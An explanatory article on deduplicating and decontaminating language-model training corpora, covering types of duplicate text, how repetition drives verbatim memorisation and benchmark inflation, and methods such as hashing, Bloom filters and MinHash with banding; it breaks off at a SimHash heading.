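# Deduplicating language-model training data: effects on verbatim copying and on benchmark scores

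## Duplicate text in training corpora and the two problems it causes

A large language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it on a corpus, a collection of documents that comes mostly from the public web. Web corpora hold many passages several times over, and some also hold the questions on which the developers will later test the model. Deduplication means finding repeated text within the training corpus and deleting some or all of the extra copies. Decontamination means finding test items in the corpus and deleting the text that contains them. Readers easily confuse the two because both involve comparing text and deleting matches, and technical reports often put them under one heading.

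### How a model learns from a corpus

In the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict each token of a text from the ones before it. The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models describes the procedure in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models. The model works through sequences of about 8,000 tokens of web text, code and other material. When it gives the actual next token a low probability, the loss (the negative logarithm of that probability) is high. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise that probability slightly. Four of the six models went through 22 trillion tokens this way.

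Web-scale training makes few full passes, or epochs, over the corpus. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained their models for about two epochs. In *MobileLLM-R2*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) allowed at most four passes over any one source. So when a model trains on the same passage hundreds of times, it is almost always because the corpus contains hundreds of copies.

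Developers test a model on held-out data, which is text they keep out of training. This may be a slice of the corpus, called a validation set, or a benchmark, which is a published set of questions with known answers, such as the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

A program generates text from a language model by repeatedly picking a next token according to the model's probabilities and appending it. Sometimes the result is a word-for-word passage from the training data, which is called verbatim emission or regurgitation. Lee and colleagues counted a generated token as copied when it belonged to a run of 50 tokens that occurs exactly in the training data.

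Extraction means recovering training text from a model by prompting or sampling it. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveys the methods. A simple one gives the model the opening of a training passage and checks whether it produces the rest. A passage's extraction risk is the probability that someone can extract it using a stated procedure. The procedure matters because repeated random sampling recovers passages that the single most likely continuation misses. Membership inference only tries to guess from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. One basic method uses only the model's loss on the text, assuming that the loss is lower for training texts.

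### Four kinds of duplicate

Whether a text counts as a repeat depends on how much difference the comparison allows. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens or words. For example, a web page consisting only of the sentence "The ferry to the island leaves at nine every morning" has ten words and therefore eight 3-grams, from "the ferry to" to "nine every morning".

| Kind | Definition | Example |
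|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | A document or passage that occurs more than once, character for character or token for token | The ferry to the island leaves at nine every morning. |
| Near-duplicate | A document that shares most of its n-grams with another document | Posted 3 May. The ferry to the island leaves at nine every morning. |
| Fuzzy duplicate | A passage that matches another except for some replaced, inserted or reordered tokens | The boat to the island leaves at nine each morning. |
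| Semantic duplicate | A text with the same meaning as another but different wording, such as a paraphrase or translation | Every day at 9 a.m. a boat sails for the island. |

The page with the added date keeps all eight of the original 3-grams. Replacing two of the ten words leaves four of them. The paraphrase has none, so methods that count shared n-grams miss it.

A passage can have several kinds of copies at once. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a search for fuzzy duplicates of sequences that occur repeatedly in The Pile, a large open training corpus. Of the sequences with 32 exact copies, one in ten also had more than 32 fuzzy duplicates. This is a lower bound because the search covered only sequences that were themselves repeated. A count of exact copies can therefore understate by half or more how often a model encountered a passage in training.

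Terminology varies across papers. The step that *Olmo 3* (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) calls fuzzy deduplication removes near-duplicates, which are whole documents that are nearly identical.

### Where the repeats come from

In an extreme case of duplication, Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence 61,036 times in the training portion of C4, a corpus of about 360 million web documents. The sentence, which recommends wedding designs, begins "by combining fantastic ideas, interesting arrangements, and follow the current trends". The builders of C4 had already tried to remove repeats by computing a hash, a short numerical fingerprint, of every paragraph and dropping paragraphs whose hashes matched. Changing a single character changes the hash, so the sentence may have survived because the paragraphs containing it differed elsewhere.

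Much repetition comes from templates. Lee and colleagues judged that much of the near-duplicate text in C4 was computer-generated and identical except for names, places, products and dates. For example, two C4 pages advertise flights in almost the same words, one from Halifax to Basel and the other from Maui to Dubrovnik. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) reports 1.8 million copies of a single notice in the web corpus OSCAR telling visitors to register before they log in.

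Licences and other legal text spread in a similar way. In the earlier report *K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team sorted its near-duplicates by cluster size. Clusters of 1,000 documents or more usually held generic text that companies reuse across sites, such as disclaimers and terms and conditions. Small clusters were typically versions of one page, such as a staff list, edited over the years.

Those successive versions end up in the same corpus because crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, return to the same sites. K2-V2 drew on 99 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, along with curated collections. Removing exact duplicates alone cut the pool from 48.83 billion documents to 40.21 billion. The reduction was much larger for the German academic web pages of *RefinedGAW* (2026), from 786 million extracted documents to 111 million distinct texts. Some of these copies come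 from repeated visits to one address, and others from different addresses that serve the same text. The Olmo developers also found documents copied across several domains with only the header or footer changed.

News text is often duplicated because wire services such as the Associated Press send one story to many papers, each of which may shorten or edit it, as *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) describes for the American press. Lee and colleagues found pairs of news sentences that differ only in whether the story opens with a town or with the agency's initials. The amount of duplication depends on the country's press. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) reports that deduplication removed 22.4% of the documents in an Armenian corpus dominated by news sites. The same recipe removed 0.9% of a Russian collection from the same crawler.

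Programmers copy files from one project to another. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, measured ten public code corpora and found duplicate shares between 4.7% and 68.7%, although the people who built them had taken steps to remove exact copies. (The highest figure belongs to a corpus whose entries are single functions, which repeat more readily than whole files.)

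Developers also create duplicates when they combine overlapping datasets, even if each dataset contains no repeats. The pool that Zhao and colleagues assembled from 194 sources included three web datasets derived from Common Crawl, two collections of arXiv papers and two copies of Wikipedia. Deduplication removed 11.6% of the pool's tokens, most of them shared between the Common Crawl derivatives.

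Quotation also produces duplicate text. Lee and colleagues argue that long identical strings seldom arise independently. If two documents share such a string, either one document derives from the other or both quote a common source.

### How much of a corpus is repetition

In 2021, Lee and colleagues measured duplication in four English corpora. They looked for near-duplicate documents, and for tokens inside passages of at least 50 tokens that also occur elsewhere in the training data.

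| Corpus | Contents | Near-duplicate documents | Tokens in repeated 50-token passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | General web pages | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews | News articles | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| LM1B | Single sentences from news | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B | Wikipedia articles | 0.39% | 2.76% |

The passage measure usually finds more duplication, since an otherwise original document can contain a copied paragraph. LM1B is the exception because 90% of its entries are shorter than 50 tokens, too short to match. RealNews has the most duplication, even though its builders had deduplicated it. They compared only the first 100 characters of each article, which misses copies of a wire story with a new opening line.

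Near-duplicate clusters in C4 vary widely in size, which the averages don't show. Most, 1.8 million, are pairs, but 280 clusters contain more than 5,000 documents each, and one contains 250,933.

C4 had already gone through one round of cleaning, so 3.04% is not the natural rate of repetition on the web. Elazar and colleagues, counting only exact copies, found that about half the documents in RedPajama, another open corpus, were duplicates. In The Pile the share exceeded 60%, partly because its builders had deliberately included some sources several times to give them more weight.

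### Copied text and unreliable scores

A model is more likely to reproduce a passage word for word if the passage occurs many times in the training corpus. Some of the copied text is personal. For example, researchers have extracted working phone numbers and chat usernames from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. Lee and colleagues add that even public personal details can violate someone's expectations of privacy when they reappear in a surprising context. Copying can also violate copyright, which Xiong and colleagues list with privacy among the main risks. However, much of the copied text that Lee and colleagues examined was fairly innocuous, and they did not separate harmful copying from harmless, so a copying rate doesn't show how often copying causes harm.

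The other problem is contamination, the presence of test items or close versions of them in the training data. A model trained on a question and its answer may reproduce the answer without being able to work it out. Score inflation is the part of a test score that is due to contamination and would disappear on unseen items of the same kind. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) points out that benchmark scores also guide the choice between successive versions of a model during training, so inflated scores can lead a team to keep a worse one.

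Benchmark test questions enter training corpora by several routes. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a study built on a search tool for web-scale corpora, traced individual cases and found that some benchmarks take their questions from the web, online quizzes borrow questions from benchmarks, and blogs and papers quote them as examples. The K2 Team also lists synthetic training data generated from benchmark problems and public datasets that include their own test questions. Exposure varies widely between benchmarks. Elazar and colleagues searched four corpora for 82 test sets and found no trace of 67, but RedPajama contained the whole test set of COPA, a commonsense reasoning benchmark.

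### Deduplication and decontamination are separate jobs

Deduplication would delete 61,035 of the 61,036 copies of the wedding sentence in C4, but decontamination would leave them all because the sentence belongs to no benchmark. If a single blog post quotes a GSM8K test question with its solution, decontamination would delete the question, while deduplication would leave it because it has no match.

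Deduplication looks for text that repeats within the corpus and normally keeps one copy, while decontamination removes every copy of text that matches an outside list of test items. If forty quiz sites carry the same benchmark question, perfect deduplication still leaves one copy for the model to train on.

The K2 Team's K2-V2 paper lists preventing overlap between training and test text among the benefits of near-deduplication. This is true for a validation set cut from the same corpus, provided it is compared with the training text during deduplication. Lee and colleagues did this, keeping the validation copy of each match and deleting the training copy. The claim does not hold for a benchmark published elsewhere, unless someone adds that benchmark to the comparison.

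Model reports from 2026 typically describe both removing duplicates from training data and checking that data against evaluation sets. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one process that removes duplicates within and across its sources and a separate check against evaluation data. K2-Horizon and MobileLLM-R2 also document both steps, as does *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) for a corpus of synthetic science text. One exception is *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a training corpus translated into 36 languages. It calls n-gram decontamination standard practice, but the corpus was released without it.

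## Why models reproduce repeated text

If a corpus contains a passage a hundred times, one epoch of training adjusts the model's parameters towards the same wording a hundred times. Each adjustment is small, but together they can make the passage likely enough for the model to produce it word for word.

### How small updates add up

If a corpus holds many copies of "The ferry to the island leaves at nine every morning", each copy raises the probability of "leaves" after "The ferry to the island", then of "at" after "leaves", and so on to the end. A hundred copies all raise the probability of the same continuation, whereas a hundred differently worded sentences about ferries would spread their effect over many. Each copy has less effect as the model learns the passage, because the size of the gradient on a token's score is proportional to one minus the probability the model already gives that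 token. A token at 0.99 gets a tenth of the gradient of a token at 0.90.

A passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) gives the example of a passage of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.90, which has a probability of about 0.5% as a whole. The table extends this example for illustration, since the tokens of a real passage never all have the same probability.

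| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 in a row | Average number of attempts to get the passage once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | About 1 in 10^15 | About 10^15 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 194 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 13 |
| 0.99 | 60% | 1.7 |

Raising the probability of each token in a 50-token passage by a tenth, from 0.90 to 0.99, makes the whole passage 117 times as likely. So a few more copies in the training data can turn a passage the model almost never generates into one it generates regularly. But if 49 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one, perhaps a digit in a phone number, has a probability of 0.01, the passage's probability drops to 0.6%.

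These figures apply when a program draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) describes how to compute the probability of generating a passage directly, without running thousands of attempts. For top-k sampling, which allows only the k most likely tokens at each step, the method sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero, rescales the remaining k to sum to one, and adds up the logarithms of the passage's token probabilities.

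Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it gives the same output every time for a given prompt. As *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out, any given continuation therefore has a probability of either 0 or 1. If the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to each token of a 50-token passage, greedy decoding produces the passage every time, while random sampling produces it about once in 194 attempts.

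### Other text overwrites a passage between copies

Between copies of a passage, the model trains on a lot of other text, which can undo part of the earlier copy's effect. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, measured this in Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released the training data and snapshots of the models from throughout training.

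At each training step, the model's loss on a given passage rises or falls slightly. Eichin and colleagues split that change into contributions from the individual texts used in the step. The size of each contribution depends on how sensitive the passage's loss is to changes in the parameters, how far the text moves the parameters, and how closely that movement follows the direction that would lower the passage's loss. They measure this alignment as a cosine, which is positive when the text helps the model learn the passage and negative when it hinders learning.

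A passage counted as memorised if the finished model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly under greedy decoding. In the model with about a billion parameters, memorised passages had a cosine with their own updates of 0.3 to 0.4 if they had more than five copies, and about 0.25 if they had five or fewer. Passages the model had not memorised had a cosine of about 0.18, even if they appeared often in the corpus.

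The memorised passages with many copies also had a negative cosine with the rest of the training text. The cosine turned negative within the first few hundred steps and became more so until the end of training. Training on other text kept weakening the model's memory of these passages, and new copies kept restoring it. For the rarer memorised passages the cosine stayed near zero, which may explain how the model retains them from few copies or only one.

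The evidence for this account is fairly thin. Each group had only 32 passages. Eichin and colleagues also simulated the updates by adding the passages to a batch of training text at saved snapshots, because tracing the real occurrences would have been impractical. However, if the account is right, a model should forget even heavily repeated text once it stops seeing copies, and a separate experiment, described below, found this.

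### The measurements of 2022

Two studies from 2022 established a relation between how many times a text appears in the training data and how often models copy it. The models were small by current standards, and both studies relied on repetition already in the corpora.

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) studied the text that models generate without a prompt. They used models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters trained on C4 or on OpenWebText, another web corpus. For each passage of 100 characters, they counted its exact copies in the training data and its appearances in a large quantity of generated text. The models produced a passage with ten copies about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one, whereas a model that replayed its training data would produce it only ten times as often.

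The models that Kandpal and colleagues studied very rarely produced passages that appeared only once in the training data, and they produced even repeated passages less often than if they had simply replayed that data. Kandpal and colleagues did not explain why the rate rises so steeply with the number of copies, and they called for further study. Part of the reason is probably that a passage's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so a modest gain on every token becomes a large gain for the passage.

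The rise was similar for passages of different lengths and for every model they tested. Other factors moved the whole curve up or down:

- **Model size.** The model with 345 million parameters copied more than the one with 117 million at every copy count, although the two had almost the same training.
- **Sampling method.** Methods that favour likely tokens, such as top-k sampling with a small k, produced more copied text than plain random sampling. No method produced much text that had few copies.
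- **Epochs.** Training for twice as many epochs roughly tripled the copying at every copy count.

Models reproduce a passage a thousand times as often when the training data contains ten times as many copies of it, so doubling the copies multiplies the rate of reproduction by about eight. Doubling the epochs also doubles how often the model trains on the passage, but the rate only triples. This is probably because an extra epoch repeats all the competing text too, while an extra copy raises the passage's share of the corpus.

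In the other study, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues measured prompted extraction. They gave models the opening of a training sequence and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 50 tokens exactly. They tested the four GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on The Pile, on sequences that occurred between 2 and 900 times.

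Each doubling of the number of times a sequence appeared in the training data added about the same number of percentage points to the share of sequences that the models copied verbatim. With 150 tokens of prompt, the model with 2.7 billion parameters completed 53.6% of the sequences that occurred 100 times. A model ten times larger completed about 19 percentage points more of the test sequences. Longer prompts also raised the share, with the largest model completing 33% of the sequences after 50 tokens of prompt and 65% after 450.

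These percentages come from a sample in which Carlini and colleagues deliberately over-represented repeated text. From a random sample of The Pile, they estimated that at least 1% of the corpus was extractable from the largest model. Given the same prompts, a GPT-2 model trained on different data completed about 6% of the sequences, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of the sequences GPT-2 completed were text, such as number sequences, that a model can continue without having trained on it.

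The two studies found curves of different shapes because they measured different things. Kandpal and colleagues measured how often a passage appears in text the model generates freely, which can vary by many orders of magnitude. Carlini and colleagues measured the share of passages that pass a yes-or-no test, which cannot exceed 100%.

### Separating repetition from ease of learning

In both studies, how often a passage was repeated depended on how often it appeared on the web. Heavily repeated web text, such as licences and navigation menus, is often simple, and a model may learn it quickly for that reason. The kind of text that gets repeated could therefore explain part of any rise in copying with the number of copies.

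Carlini and colleagues found that T5, a family of models that learn to fill in deleted words, memorised at least 6.2% of the sequences that occurred 138 to 158 times, but less than 5.1% of those that occurred 159 to 196 times. The sequences in the less-repeated group were mainly blank space, which is easy to predict.

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, measured a sequence's simplicity by how much a standard compression program could shrink it. Memorisation rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, as in the GPT-Neo models, but simple sequences needed fewer copies than complex ones to be memorised. Two passages with the same number of copies can therefore have very different risks of extraction.

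To isolate the effect of repetition, experimenters have to control which passages are repeated. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hubble* at a larger scale than earlier controlled studies. They trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens of filtered, deduplicated web text. For some models, they added passages from books and recent Wikipedia articles, biographies of real and invented people, chat logs and benchmark questions to the training data. They randomly assigned each item to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies.

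Random assignment gives every group the same mix of simple and complex text, apart from chance. If the model reproduces the 64-copy group more often than the 4-copy group, the extra copies are the cause. The zero-copy group shows how well the model does on similar text it hasn't trained on. Wei and colleagues also deleted 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the inserted items, to keep the copy counts accurate. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus, too little to affect the models' general ability.

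The results include a membership inference test that uses only the model's loss. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen inserted text has a lower loss than a randomly chosen text from the zero-copy group. A value of 0.5 means the test does no better than guessing, and 1.0 means it always tells the two apart. All the models here trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies | Passages from little-read books, 1B model | Same passages, 8B model | Invented biographies, 1B model | Same biographies, 8B model |
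|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The models reproduced almost nothing from text that appeared once in the training data, but they always reproduced some of the text that appeared 256 times. On the book passages, the larger model reproduced as much after 16 copies as the smaller one did after 64.

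Models need to see more copies of a passage to reproduce it word for word than to show a detectable change in loss. Wei and colleagues gave the models the first 50 tokens of each passage and compared the models' next 100 tokens with the original. For the Wikipedia passages in the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens, the loss differed measurably with four or more copies, but exact reproduction rose only with 16 or more. A book's popularity made no noticeable difference in the 1B models and only a slight one in the 8B models.

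An attacker who prompted the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens with the rest of a person's biography could recover a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy, even when the training data contained only 16 copies of the biography. Attackers who had only the person's name were much less successful. Wei and colleagues also trained models on differently worded versions of each biography instead of identical copies. An attacker with only a name could then pick the right detail from a list more accurately than with identical copies, at least in the 8B model at high copy counts. Repetition that exact matching would miss can therefore still expose personal facts.

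### Corpus size and position in training

Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, so each text's share of the larger corpus was one-fifth as large. Nearly every measure of memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies in models trained on the larger corpus. They concluded that the risk depends on a text's frequency relative to corpus size, and recommended diluting sensitive text with more data.

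*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), an insertion study, reports that 94% of the memorised sequences in a sample from a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples.

Dilution helps only if the added data contains few further copies. A larger crawl usually contains more copies of the same licences and wire stories, so their share may hardly fall. Wei and colleagues also compared only two corpus sizes, both far below the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3 models. Their results show the direction of the effect, but a developer can't use them to work out how many copies are safe in a corpus of that size.

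To test the effect of timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more 1B models on 100 billion tokens and confined the insertions to one half or one quarter of training. When the insertions came only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them, but when they came only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when they were spread throughout. Snapshots taken during training showed that memorisation of texts with 256 copies rose while the insertions continued and then decayed, which is the forgetting that the work on Pythia predicts.

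Wei and colleagues therefore suggest placing sensitive text early in training, but developers can do this only if they know which text is sensitive. In a shuffled corpus, unidentified duplicates appear throughout training, including near the end.

### How the curve behaves between 1 and 128 copies

von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, ran a controlled test with finer steps. They trained models of 3 billion parameters on about 103 billion tokens, including book excerpts with 12 different copy counts from 1 to 128. Before assigning the counts, they removed similar excerpts and balanced the groups by how predictable the text was to a model that had not trained on it.

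Under ordinary training, extraction stayed low when text had few copies, then grew with the logarithm of the number of copies and levelled off. Extraction was uncommon even with up to 128 copies. Given a 100-token prompt, the model assigned the correct next 32 tokens a probability of at least 0.1% in 3,279 of about 337,000 places tested (roughly 1%). It recalled the beginnings of excerpts far better than places chosen at random.

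A matching model was also trained to fill in the middle of a text. For this format, the training program cuts each document at two random points and moves the middle section to the end, so repeated copies of an excerpt reach the model in different arrangements. This model met the 0.1% threshold in only 2,230 places, but its extraction rate grew roughly in proportion to the copy count, without levelling off, and overtook the ordinary model's at 128 copies. These results fit the idea that ordinary copies lead a model to reproduce text because each one trains it on exactly the same sequence of predictions.

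### What removing copies would do

The 2022 result for unprompted text allows a rough estimate of the effect of deduplication. If ten copies of a passage lead to 1,000 times as much copying as one, and the relation is a straight line on logarithmic scales, then copying grows with the cube of the number of copies. A model that produces a passage with ten copies once in every 1,000 outputs would then produce it about once in every million if deduplication left a single copy.

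| Copies left in the corpus | Copying compared with ten copies | Outputs per appearance in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1/8 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 1/125 | 125,000 |
| 1 | 1/1,000 | 1,000,000 |

For a passage with ten copies in the training data, deleting half the copies would prevent seven in eight of its appearances in the model's output, and keeping only one would prevent 999 in 1,000. These figures assume that the 2022 relation holds for the model in question, which may be thousands of times larger than those Kandpal and colleagues tested, and that the relation is causal. Part of the thousandfold difference may exist because passages with ten copies are easier to learn, and deleting copies would not remove that part. Kandpal and colleagues compared models trained with and without duplicates and found that the deduplicated models produced about 20 times less copied text,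 a large reduction but well short of a thousandfold.

The estimate does not apply when someone already has the opening of the passage and uses it as a prompt. In that case, the GPT-Neo results imply that each halving of the number of copies lowers the extraction rate by a fixed number of percentage points. Cutting a passage from 800 copies to 400 would then help about as much as cutting it from 10 to 5, and both would help much less than the table suggests.

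The estimate also assumes that the deduplication program finds every copy. If it deletes nine exact copies but leaves a dozen fuzzy duplicates, the model still trains on nearly the same wording many times. Even partial overlap with other text seems to matter, at least in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) compared memorised and unmemorised sequences that a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model had learned in similar ways. In most datasets, the memorised sequences shared far more 8-grams with the rest of the fine-tuning data. For one group of mathematical texts, the median overlap was about 4,700 for memorised sequences and 35 for the others. The exception was emails from the energy company Enron, where the unmemorised sequences had more overlap.

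## How to find duplicates

C4 contains 360 million documents, which form about 6.5 × 10^16 pairs. A program that compared a billion pairs every second would need two years to check them all. Practical methods avoid this by computing a short value for each document or passage, or by sorting the text, so that copies end up next to each other.

Pipelines usually run the fastest method first, so that the slower ones have less text to process. *Olmo 3* describes deleting identical documents first, then near-duplicates, then repeated passages. The near-duplicate step would also catch identical documents, but the paper reports that removing them beforehand makes the whole process much faster.

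### Hashing whole documents

Identical texts always have the same hash, a number computed from the text, and two different texts almost never share a 128-bit hash. A program computes the hash of each document, sorts the hashes and deletes every document whose hash has already occurred. It reads the text once and stores only 16 bytes per document.

The Olmo developers applied this to 38.7 billion web documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl. Hashing within each snapshot removed 24% of the documents, and a second pass across all snapshots removed another 43% of the original total. The first pass alone would have left nearly two-thirds of the exact copies in place.

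Some pipelines compare web addresses before comparing text. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens, reports that keeping one document per address removed 53.2% of the documents. Comparing the text then removed 14.9% of the rest. The address check takes very little compute, but it also discards all but one version of a page that changed between crawls.

Changing a single character gives a different hash, so many developers first normalise the text by removing differences they consider unimportant. *K2-V2* describes a typical recipe, in which the K2 Team converted everything to lower case and deleted punctuation, line breaks, tabs and surplus spaces before its near-duplicate step. The program uses the normalised text only for matching.

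In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues at Tencent replace every number, including dates and prices, with a placeholder before hashing. Two notices that differ only in their dates then have the same hash. They leave code unchanged, since changing a constant can change what a program does. A similar problem can arise in prose, where two weather reports that differ only in temperature would count as copies.

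### Bloom filters

A Bloom filter records which documents a program has already processed, using less memory than a list of hashes. It is an array of m bits that all start at 0. For each document, the program computes k hash functions, each of which gives one position in the array. If any of those k bits is still 0, the document is new, so the program keeps it and sets the bits to 1. If all k bits are already 1, the program deletes the document as a duplicate.

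A true copy always points to bits that are already 1, so the method never misses one. However, earlier documents may have set all k bits by chance, and then the program deletes a document that has no copy. Huang (2025), in *Improve MinhashLSH for Deduplication on Large Scale Dataset*, gives the standard formulas for choosing the size of the filter, where n is the number of distinct documents and ε the acceptable rate of such false positives:

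m = −n ln ε / (ln 2)^2

k = (m / n) ln 2

Huang set the false-positive rate ε to 1 in 100,000, which requires 24 bits per document and 17 hash functions. A Bloom filter for a billion documents then takes up 3 GB, compared with 16 GB for a list of 128-bit hashes.

The developer has to choose n, the planned number of distinct documents, in advance. If a filter with these settings receives twice that number, it wrongly flags about 0.9% of new documents as duplicates, roughly 900 times the intended rate. Developers also can't remove one dataset from the filter later, because documents from different datasets may have set the same bits.

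To find exact duplicates, the K2 Team ran 48.83 billion documents through a Bloom filter built for 1 billion, with the false-positive rate (ε) set to 1 in 1,000. A single filter of that size would have filled up early and flagged nearly every later document as a duplicate. The team probably used a separate filter for each snapshot, since K2-V2 calls the step "local" and the 99 snapshots average about 490 million documents. If so, identical pages in different snapshots remained until the near-duplicate step.

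### MinHash for near-duplicate documents

Two pages that differ only in a date have different hashes but share most of their n-grams. Jaccard similarity measures this overlap. It treats each document as a set of n-grams and divides the number of n-grams that occur in both documents by the number that occur in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A one-sentence page about a ferry has eight 3-grams, and a version that begins "Posted 3 May" has the same eight plus three more, so their Jaccard similarity is 8/11, or 0.73. If the page had 300 words, the same three extra words would lower the similarity only to 0.99. A fixed threshold such as 0.8 therefore misses many near-duplicates among short texts.

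Longer n-grams also give the same pair of documents a lower similarity, because replacing one word changes up to three 3-grams but up to thirteen 13-grams. K2-V2 uses 13-grams, while CuratorKIT, a data-cleaning tool by Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), uses runs of three characters by default. A threshold of 0.8 can therefore be much stricter in one pipeline than in another.

Computing Jaccard similarity for every pair would take too long. MinHash replaces each document's n-grams with a short signature from which a program can estimate the similarity:

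1. Apply a hash function to every n-gram in the document and keep only the smallest value.
2. Repeat this with many different hash functions.
3. Store the smallest values, in order, as the document's signature.

Suppose a program applies one hash function to every n-gram in two documents. Each distinct n-gram is equally likely to have the smallest value. If the n-gram with the smallest value occurs in both documents, they have the same minimum; otherwise their minimums differ. The probability that the minimums match is therefore the documents' Jaccard similarity, and the share of matching positions in their signatures estimates it.

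More hash functions make the estimate more precise. With k hash functions and a true similarity of J, the standard error is the square root of J(1 − J)/k. At a similarity of 0.8, K2-V2's 128 hash functions give a standard error of about 0.035, and the 9,000 that Lee and colleagues used give about 0.004.

#### Dividing signatures into bands

Signatures make each comparison fast but don't reduce the number of pairs to compare. Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) reduces that number by dividing each signature into r bands of b values and combining the values in each band into a single key. Two documents become a candidate pair if they have the same key in at least one band. The program finds these pairs by sorting or grouping the keys, so it never compares most pairs of documents.

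If two documents have Jaccard similarity s, all b values in a given band agree with probability s^b. At least one value in that band differs with probability 1 − s^b, and this happens in all r bands with probability (1 − s^b)^r. The probability that the documents become a candidate pair is therefore

1 − (1 − s^b)^r

Lee and colleagues used word 5-grams and r = 450 bands of b = 20 hashes each. Two documents with a similarity of 0.8 match in a given band with probability 0.8^20, about 1.2%, but they match in at least one of the 450 bands 99.5% of the time. At a similarity of 0.6, the chance of a match is about 1 in 27,000 for a given band and 1.6% across all the bands. They also tried a stricter version for pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9, using only 40 bands of 20.

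Later pipelines use far fewer hash functions. Olmo 3 uses 26 bands of 11 hashes. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, uses 8 bands of 8, and *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a Somali web corpus, uses 16 bands of 4. The table gives the probability that each setting makes two documents a candidate pair.

| Values per band (b) | Bands (r) | Similarity 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
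| 20 | 450 | 1.6% | 30% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 40 | 0.15% | 3.1% | 37% | 99.4% |
| 11 | 26 | 9% | 41% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 8 | 13% | 38% | 77% | 99% |
| 4 | 16 | 89% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

More values per band make the curve steeper, and more bands shift it towards lower similarities. With 8 bands of 8, nearly a quarter of pairs at exactly 0.8 escape. With 16 bands of 4, almost none do, but most pairs at 0.6 also become candidates, and the program has to reject them in a later check. (Readers comparing papers should look at which letter means what, because SomaliWeb v1 and many others use b for the number of bands and r for the values in each.)

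#### Cost

Lee and colleagues chose their settings to miss very few duplicates, and they note that settings requiring less computation could give similar results. Their near-duplicate search of C4 used about 41.5 kWh, less than 1% of the energy they estimate for training one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the corpus.

At larger scales the main limit is memory, since the program must store the band keys of every document it has kept. In *PUFFER*, Yang, Aldape and Millidge (2026) measured about 6.5 KB per document for an ordinary in-memory table. Their test run exceeded its 900 GiB limit after 174 million documents, less than half the number in C4.

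*LSHBloom* (2024) introduced one remedy, replacing the table with one Bloom filter per band. On an 80 GB corpus, Huang found that this cut memory use by 87.2% and running time by 38.4%, with nearly the same decisions about which documents were duplicates. False positives add up across bands, but with 16 bands and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 per filter, they affect only about 0.016% of documents.

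PUFFER keeps the keys in sorted files on disk and finds matches by binary search. With 16 bands of 8-byte keys, it uses 128 bytes per document. It screened and indexed a billion documents in about 1.75 hours in a single process, excluding the time to compute the keys, whereas LSHBloom reached 600 million in ten hours. Unlike a Bloom filter, the files record which dataset each key came from, so a developer can remove a dataset later.

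#### SimHash

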